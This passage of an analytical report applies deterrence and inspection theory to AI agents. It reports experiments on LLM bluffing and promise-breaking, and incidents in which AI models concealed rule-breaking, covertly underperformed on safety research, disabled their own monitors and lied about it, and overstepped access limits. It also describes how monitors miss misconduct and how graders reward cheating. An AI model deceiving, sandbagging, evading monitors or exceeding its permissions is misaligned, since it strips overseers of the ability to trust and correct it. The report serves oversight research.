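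1 − δ > 0.85δ,

which means whenever δ is below about 0.54.

A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because a user who expected only honest reports would not trust it less after a failure. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that, after one particular outcome, the user is undecided about trusting it again. Making the agent even more patient changes how the user treats it in the second round but not how often it bluffs, much as a harsher penalty in the inspection game left the rate of cheating unchanged.

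The agent might also hide an easy task by reporting low confidence. This happens in equilibrium only if the user takes low confidence as a better sign of an easy task than high confidence. Honest agents report every easy task as easy, so she can read reports this way only if she believes that strategic agents outnumber honest ones. This condition does not depend on the fee.

#### What the model did

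Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, its true chance of success, the user's current beliefs and the weights on the two rounds. They also told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability and should maximise its total payoff. Before choosing a report, it had to write down the payoff it expected from each option. The researchers combined 25 sets of beliefs with four values of δ, and for each of the 100 combinations they asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard task.

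The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had just been told it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so nearly all of its misreporting was exaggeration. The table compares how often it bluffed on hard tasks with the equilibrium prediction, in situations where the user would trust a high report.

| Reputation | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.35 |
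|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Robust, observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For fragile reputations, the model's bluffing hardly varied among the three higher values of δ and rose at the lowest one, as the theory predicts. However, the averages match closely partly by coincidence, since the predicted rate varies from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between roughly 52% and 62%. For robust reputations, the model bluffed much less than it safely could have, and its bluffing varied with δ when there was no reason for it to.

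The payoffs the model wrote down suggest that it held back from bluffing because it underestimated the user's trust. It usually acted on its own figures, choosing the better option 95% of the time when the two differed in value. But it estimated the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68% on average, in situations where she was certain to. With a robust reputation, it was also certain to receive its second fee, but it expected less than half of that fee. A model that judged users more accurately might therefore bluff more.

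The model's response to δ also depended on the wording of the request. Reducing δ from 0.95 to 0.35 raised the bluffing rate by 15 percentage points in the main version. The rise was 22 points when the researchers told the model to think through the effects on both rounds without writing down payoffs, and only about one point when they asked it to state how it expected the user to respond. The overall bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions. This variation makes it hard to attribute any particular degree of patience to the model. The model was also told to play a strategic agent and pursue fees, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would pursue them unprompted.

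#### Confidence on real questions

Arghal and colleagues also asked the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once inside the game, without telling it its chance of success. They compared 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right than when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
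| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Its confidence reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to a user deciding what to delegate. More than half of the reports inside the game were of complete certainty. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. A longer and more distracting prompt might explain part of the drop, but whatever the cause, stated confidence rose and the reports became less informative.

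#### What the bluffing would cost

No human user took part in the first experiment, so Arghal and colleagues calculated how much worse a hypothetical user would do with the model than with an honest agent. If she took the model's reports at face value, she would lose 68% of the gains from delegation, averaged over all the situations. Delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 compared with doing it herself, but delegating a hard one loses her 0.45, so each successful bluff cancels the gain from nearly two honest reports.

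A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed, and had accurate beliefs about the agents she might meet, could recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If the model gives the same report on most easy and hard tasks, she can distrust the report but can't tell from it whether a task is easy or hard.

More capable agents would reduce the harm. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would break even when about 64% of them had high ability. If all of them had low ability, she would lose 5.6 times what she would have gained from honest agents. If all had high ability, she would lose 36% of what she would have gained from honest ones. Suspicion can also do harm. Once more than about 73% of agents have high ability, a user who knows how they bluff but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes them, because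 she turns away agents worth using.

These figures depend on the assumption that every strategic agent bluffs on all hard tasks in the second round, which the researchers did not test. The calculation also applies the behaviour of a high-ability agent to low-ability ones, although the model bluffed about 11 points less often when told its ability was low. On the other hand, the calculation used the version of the prompt that led to the smallest loss, and the version that led to the largest raised the loss to 85%.

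### Promises between language models

The Confidence Game ends after two rounds, whereas Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language models play together for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. Afterwards it saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and they played six games that set individual gain against the good of the group in different ways.

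How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97% of the time when players split a restaurant bill equally and each could order an expensive dish, but 15% of the time when everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. In the effort game, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its recorded decisions. By the rule of three, that record would put its rate of promise-breaking in that game below about 0.3%. Yet the record was almost no guide to the model's conduct in a game where one player had to accept a loss to save the rest, in which it broke its word 62% of the time.

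Where promise-breaking was most common, in more than 90% of cases the model had already written in its private plan that it intended to deviate. Shi and colleagues note that a written plan may not reflect how the model chose its action. Some broken promises were not attempts to exploit anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

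Repetition had mixed effects. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, before it had seen any results, then 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% of its promises in every round of the same game. In the game about bearing a cost for the group, GPT-5.2 broke more promises over time, from 10% in the first round to at least 33% from the fifth round on, perhaps because it learned that others would volunteer. When the researchers mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences lasted from the first round through the tenth.

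Every action became public after each round, so no player in these games could cheat unnoticed. The games therefore tested how models respond to known cheating, but not whether a small chance of detection would have deterred it.

### Longer games between language models

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu et al., 2026) tested the effect of the horizon more directly. Six models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. They knew the probability of another round, δ, and were told to maximise their discounted payoff. Each player received 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 3, and the cooperator lost 1. If a partner responds to a defection by defecting in every later round, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, compared with continued cooperation. Cooperation therefore gives the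 higher expected payoff if δ is above one-third.

The researchers tried six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, which give average game lengths of 3.3 to 20 rounds. All are far above the threshold, so a partner's threat to defect forever should have been enough to sustain cooperation. For most models, payoffs peaked at around 13 rounds, where cooperation was also near its highest. Beyond that, longer games helped some models and hurt others. In theory, a longer horizon makes cooperation easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee that players will settle on it, and these models often did not.

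Ten matches that Yue and colleagues published between Gemini and DeepSeek models, at δ = 0.8, show how much the opening move can affect the outcome. In five of them, both models cooperated in every round. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round and the two never settled into cooperation. Each model earned 24 points in one 12-round match, while in another of the same length, with the same models and rules, DeepSeek earned 5 and Gemini 1.

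In the main tournament, only two of the six models, Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini, earned more per round than both of the simple comparison rules, which were tit-for-tat and defecting forever after the partner's first defection. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 behaved much like the second rule and never returned to cooperation after a single defection. People in the noisy experiments were more forgiving. A model that never resumes cooperating would be a poor partner wherever honest mistakes are common, though newer models may well behave differently from GPT-4.

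### Models that know they are in an experiment

All three experiments with language models state the rules and payoffs in the prompt, so a model can probably tell that they are not ordinary work. This could distort the results in either direction. A model might bluff in an obvious game, as an honest person does at poker, but never mislead a real customer. A misaligned model with the goal of being deployed might instead behave well whenever it recognised a test.

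GPT-5.2 picked out evaluation transcripts in a study by Williams and colleagues, so a model can clearly recognise a test. It may not behave differently when it does, but because it might, a low rate of cheating in an obvious game is weak evidence of how often it would cheat in real use. Comparisons within an experiment may be more reliable than the rates themselves. If a model bluffs more when the future matters less, it can at least take the future into account, even if it would bluff less often with a real user.

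### Combinations these experiments leave out

The main experiments cover only a small part of the range that matters for a rare cheat.

| Experiment | How cheating comes to light | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Always seen | Under 7 |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | Always seen, or reported correctly 90% of the time | 10 |
| Arghal and colleagues | Only through failure on a task the user delegates | 2 |
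| Shi and colleagues | Always seen | 10 |
| Yue and colleagues | Always seen | 3 to 20 |

None of these experiments combines a low detection probability with a long horizon. Even at d = 0.1, the running example requires 51 periods, well beyond the average length of any of these games. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound concerns how a longer horizon can make up for weaker monitoring, so a test of that trade-off would have to vary both. Duffy and Yue and their colleagues varied only the horizon, and Aoyagi and colleagues varied only the monitoring.

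Checking is also free in four of the five experiments. In the fifth, the Confidence Game, the user must risk a fee and a failed task to learn anything, but can't pay for a separate audit. The user is also simulated by a formula that always makes the best choice for the current round, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real principal would keep paying for audits after hundreds of clean ones. Anthropic's study of planted commands, described earlier, comes closer to this problem because its testers became less alert as they saw more harmless requests. But the researchers planted the dangerous command themselves, so the study could not show whether the testers' inattention would lead an agent to cheat.

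These experiments also don't include a rare opportunity much larger than the usual one. An agent that cheated on one task in 10,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of cheating in a ten-round game, and an agent waiting for an exceptional prize would look perfectly cooperative. Language models make longer experiments affordable. Shi and colleagues recorded about 126,000 individual decisions, enough for 126 relationships of 1,000 rounds each. With 1,000 rounds, researchers could charge the principal for each audit, let her decide when to stop, and offer the agent a single large gain in a round she could not predict.

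## What inspections and deployed AI systems show

Real relationships last much longer than those games, but outside the laboratory nobody usually knows how much cheating went undetected. To find out, a researcher needs a second source of evidence, one that the inspected party can't influence. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found such a source for air quality in the United States.

### Air quality on the days between checks

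The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of particles in outdoor air. When a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter rules and its government can lose federal money for roads. Measuring particles takes manual work with filters, so the EPA lets many sites measure on only one day in six. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The EPA publishes the dates before each year begins.

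Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine the air around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the six-day monitoring cycle. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Hardly anything else varies on a six-day cycle. The gap was absent at sites that measured every day, and at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on what had been its monitored days. Apparently people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to other days.

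The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month were above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they were far below it. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Cities were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which urge residents to drive less and save energy. Zou couldn't observe whether factories coordinated with local governments, but large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which have spare capacity and can shift production between days.

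As in the earlier comparison of fixed and random inspections, the known dates weakened the deterrent, since polluters risked nothing on five days out of six. The known dates also made the readings less useful as evidence, because when pollution is 7% higher on unmonitored days, average pollution is nearly 6% above the level on monitored days.

Zou says random checks would be difficult in practice because the filters take intensive field and laboratory work, and local polluters might learn the dates even if they were chosen randomly. More frequent checks are an alternative. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and too small to distinguish from zero. A principal who can audit an AI system's finished tasks from complete logs doesn't need to set dates in advance that could leak.

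### The rates that developers publish

AI developers now publish figures on how often their own models misbehave. These figures include only detected cases, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how much use they cover and how many cases the developer missed.

Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. During internal testing, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic's automated monitoring also found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. Anthropic cautioned that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use.

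OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a severity level to anything suspicious. Human reviewers then investigate. In five months and tens of millions of sessions, no real conversation reached the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

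If there were 20 million sessions, the rule of three would put the rate of detected scheming below about 1.5 in 10 million. The actual rate could be higher by a factor of 1/d, where d is the fraction of scheming the monitor detects, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Its best evidence is that the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. If there had been ten such reports, d would be above 74% for cases of that kind, with 95% confidence. But misconduct that employees notice is probably also easier for the monitor to catch.

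Less than 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored, but out of 20 million sessions, that could still be nearly 20,000. These sessions come mainly from custom or local setups, so they aren't a random sample. If an agent misbehaved only in such setups, the monitored sessions could show no sign of it.

| Published finding | Counted out of | Is the miss rate known? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment by earlier versions of Mythos Preview, under 1 in 100,000 | Interactions in Anthropic's internal testing | No |
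| Clear cover-ups found by Anthropic's monitoring, under 1 in a million | Claude Code transcripts | Only for staged misconduct |
| No alerts of the highest severity | Tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding sessions | No |
| About 1,000 moderate alerts, including tests by staff | The same sessions | No |

Some published incident counts have no denominator. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by outside evaluators, includes 13 incidents from the system card for Mythos Preview, seven from Claude Opus 4.7's and one from Claude Opus 4.6's. These numbers don't show which model behaves best, because they depend on how much Anthropic used each model and how closely it looked for incidents. The evaluators also warn that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

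Deliberate searches for misbehaviour have a similar limitation. In December 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI agents to look for faults in its models. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, from РБК-Україна, explains that the results depend on the searchers' methods and resources and don't show how often the faults occur in real work. Test results could even exaggerate the problem, because OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they were being tested heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

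### How much a monitor misses

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for how likely a monitor is to detect misconduct. The company's main monitor is another language model that reads transcripts of AI agents' work after it is done. It covers most of the agents' work inside the company, though it checks only a sample of some kinds. Sampling is much more likely to catch misconduct spread over many actions than a single act.

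The monitor's current version caught between 94% and 97% of sabotage attempts in one set of staged tasks. It did worse on harder tests, catching about a third of cases in the hardest. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past it. About three-quarters of the tester's strategies largely failed, but the best one succeeded almost every time. The chance of detection therefore depends on what the agent knows about the monitor. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and exploit the weak points by itself, but acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on keeping them secret.

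The monitor also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If nearly all of that traffic was honest work, an alarm is more than 90 times as likely after the staged sabotage as after honest work. In the running example, a ratio of more than 6 was enough to deter a very patient agent. By that standard the monitor is excellent, at least against an agent that doesn't know its weak points.

However, people can't read 1% of all the traffic. A second filter discards 95% of the alarms, and a researcher sees summaries of about 30 transcripts a week. Alarms that no person sees don't deter the agent or inform the principal. When Anthropic planted five examples of misconduct in a day's traffic, four reached human review. With so few examples, the true share that would reach it could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In real use, the model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident.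 The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second filter discarded them, probably because it targets more dangerous kinds of conduct.

#### Would an agent attack only once?

Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once and so give its monitors several chances. Suppose the model attacks with probability p at each of n good opportunities, and decides independently each time. The probability of exactly one attack is

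np(1 − p)^(n−1).

The probability that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and for large n that maximum is about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

But more than half of that 63% consists of cases with no attack, which are harmless. At p = 1/n, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks more than once 26% of the time. If it attacks at all, the chance that it does so only once is 58%, and this rises as p gets smaller. Anthropic's argument therefore works for a model that attacks fairly often, such as one that averages five attacks, but not for one that rarely attacks. It also depends on all good opportunities being equally tempting, so it doesn't cover an agent that waits for an exceptional one.

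Anthropic recognises that a misaligned model might decide never to risk detection, in which case its good conduct would prove little. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see some failed attempts along the way.

In another test, Anthropic trained a misaligned model to see whether its pre-release audit would find the problem. The audit missed the misbehaviour, which occurred only under conditions that were plausible in real use but absent from both the audit and the company's current work. The monitor did catch the misbehaviour when it occurred. Audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind, but this failure shows that the conditional cheater described earlier can be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

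### Finding misconduct by comparison

Zou only had to compare two sets of days, not catch anyone polluting. OpenAI used a similar comparison on GPT-6 Astra, its leading model at the time. According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed that the model did strangely poor work on AI safety research. For example, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

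The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when they described the tasks as safety research and about 16% when they described them as work on improving AI capabilities. Telling the model to be careful widened this gap by half. Any single failure could have been an honest mistake, but a gap between matched tasks is harder to explain that way. The gap doesn't establish a motive, though Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse them openly.

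Comparisons like these can detect frequent, minor misconduct. If each grading criterion were an independent trial, about 490 criteria under each description would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 16%. A single theft in 10,000 tasks would hardly change either average, so a principal worried about rare but serious acts still has to detect the acts themselves.

### How long discovery takes

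Several incidents in 2026 came to light weeks or months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of outside organisations during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Anthropic disclosed them in July |
| Access to a Medicare portal | June | August |
| Payment from another person's cryptocurrency wallet by an OpenAI model | 26 June | OpenAI discovered it in September |
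| Attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the attack, the agents had a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that it returned after a wipe. OpenAI had also seen agents using the internet in unintended ways before July, according to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had treated one of these cases as similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly. The relevant detection probability is the chance that someone both notices misconduct and recognises how serious it is.

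The attack led OpenAI to search its older records. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous six months. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It learned of three of the four newest entries, all from June, only in August or September. In one of the four, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded hospital data.

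The cluster of incidents in May and June doesn't show that the agents behaved worse in those months. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, which may have prevented later incidents. There may also be later incidents that OpenAI hasn't found yet, since discovery takes time and the latest part of a record is usually incomplete.

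Incident counts vary with what people count. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before July. No court has tested these claims yet. Neither number can be compared directly with the 19 published incidents, and none of the three is a rate.

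#### What delay does to deterrence

Late discovery also weakens the threat of withdrawal. If D periods pass between an act of cheating and withdrawal, the condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ dδ^D v/(1 − δ).

With D = 1, this is the earlier condition for prompt withdrawal. If detection is certain, δ = 0.99 and v = 1, a delay of 100 tasks lowers the largest gain from cheating that can be deterred from 99 to about 37. A delay of 299 tasks, or three weeks for an agent that does 100 tasks a week, lowers it below the usual gain of 5. At δ = 0.999, the agent can still be deterred with a delay of about 5,000 tasks. But an agent that expects to be discovered eventually has less reason to avoid cheating again before then, since it will lose its place anyway.

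### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

The polluters in Zou's study took the monitoring schedule as given, but some inspected parties control the monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for suspicious shutdowns among more than 1,300 pollution monitors in the United States. In 14 metropolitan areas, they found groups of monitors that behaved like monitors shut down for strategic reasons. A gap in a record can therefore be evidence of misconduct even though no violation was recorded.

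Two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring in October 2026. One turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing a testing system. The other removed a monitoring tool while transferring a program, then falsely told the user it hadn't. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first act to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

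OpenAI also found several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the models followed their instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The motive makes little difference to a principal estimating d, because any task the agent does after disabling a monitor adds a clean entry to the record that isn't evidence of honesty. She should therefore count only tasks for which she can confirm the monitor was working, and investigate the rest.

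### What withdrawal means for an AI model

In the models of deterrence, the agent that cheats loses its future work, but OpenAI responded to the incidents differently. In August it paused Astra's training for two weeks and kept a larger training run for a later model on hold, as thezvi reports. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi describes another occasion, when OpenAI paused internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model in the same line.

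A pause is only a mild penalty for a patient agent, even one that values its work. If an agent has a horizon of 10,000 tasks and does 100 a week, a two-week pause would deprive it of the value of about 200 tasks, which is 2% of what it would lose by dismissal. A pause in training also doesn't stop the copies that are already at work. If many copies behave alike, each may expect the others to cause a pause whatever it does, so the threat gives it little reason to avoid cheating.

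Retraining changes a model rather than punishing it, so a model that did not care about keeping its present aims would lose nothing. A model that did care might regard retraining as a heavy loss, but since the loss would follow from detection, it could avoid it by hiding its misconduct better.

#### Rewards for cheating that nobody sees

Training can also reward the conduct that a pause is supposed to punish. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. When an automated grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model as if the work were honest, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others correct.

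Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability h, and cheating always produces an acceptable answer unless the grader detects it. The grader gives 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. Cheating then earns more on average whenever

1 − d > h.

If honest work succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, a grader that catches 11% of cheating is enough to discourage cheating. On tasks where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 95%. A penalty of 1 for detected cheating would lower that requirement to 47.5%. Developers therefore need the most reliable graders for the hardest tasks. OpenAI says difficult tasks "without a safe exit" were among the things it examined to understand the attack.

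This kind of reward works even on a model that never thinks about its future. By March, OpenAI had found no evidence that its coding agents had aims beyond the task, such as preserving themselves. Later reports are consistent with that finding. The model that used another person's cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it had permission, decided that the money was effectively abandoned and went on with its assignment. Withdrawal can't deter agents that don't look beyond the current task, but better training or blocking the opportunity to cheat might restrain them.

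#### The developer's share of the cost

The clearest consequences have been for the developer, OpenAI, which lost training time, moved computing power to alignment research and monitoring, had to notify the affected organisations and now faces California's lawsuit. Such consequences can give a developer a reason to supervise its models more closely, but they deter a model only if its goals include avoiding the developer's losses or it suffers some loss of its own.

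A developer may also search less for incidents if it expects a lawsuit over every one it finds. This matters because most of the incidents on OpenAI's page came from its own searches. But a victim or a journalist may reveal an incident first, as happened to OpenAI more than once. To encourage honest reports, a regulator could penalize developers much more heavily for incidents they concealed than for those they disclosed. The developer would then be in much the same position as an agent that is supposed to report its own violations.

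Withdrawal also does little to protect a principal if the replacement is harder to watch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, though it performed about as well on most alignment tests. A detection probability measured on one model may therefore be too high for the next.
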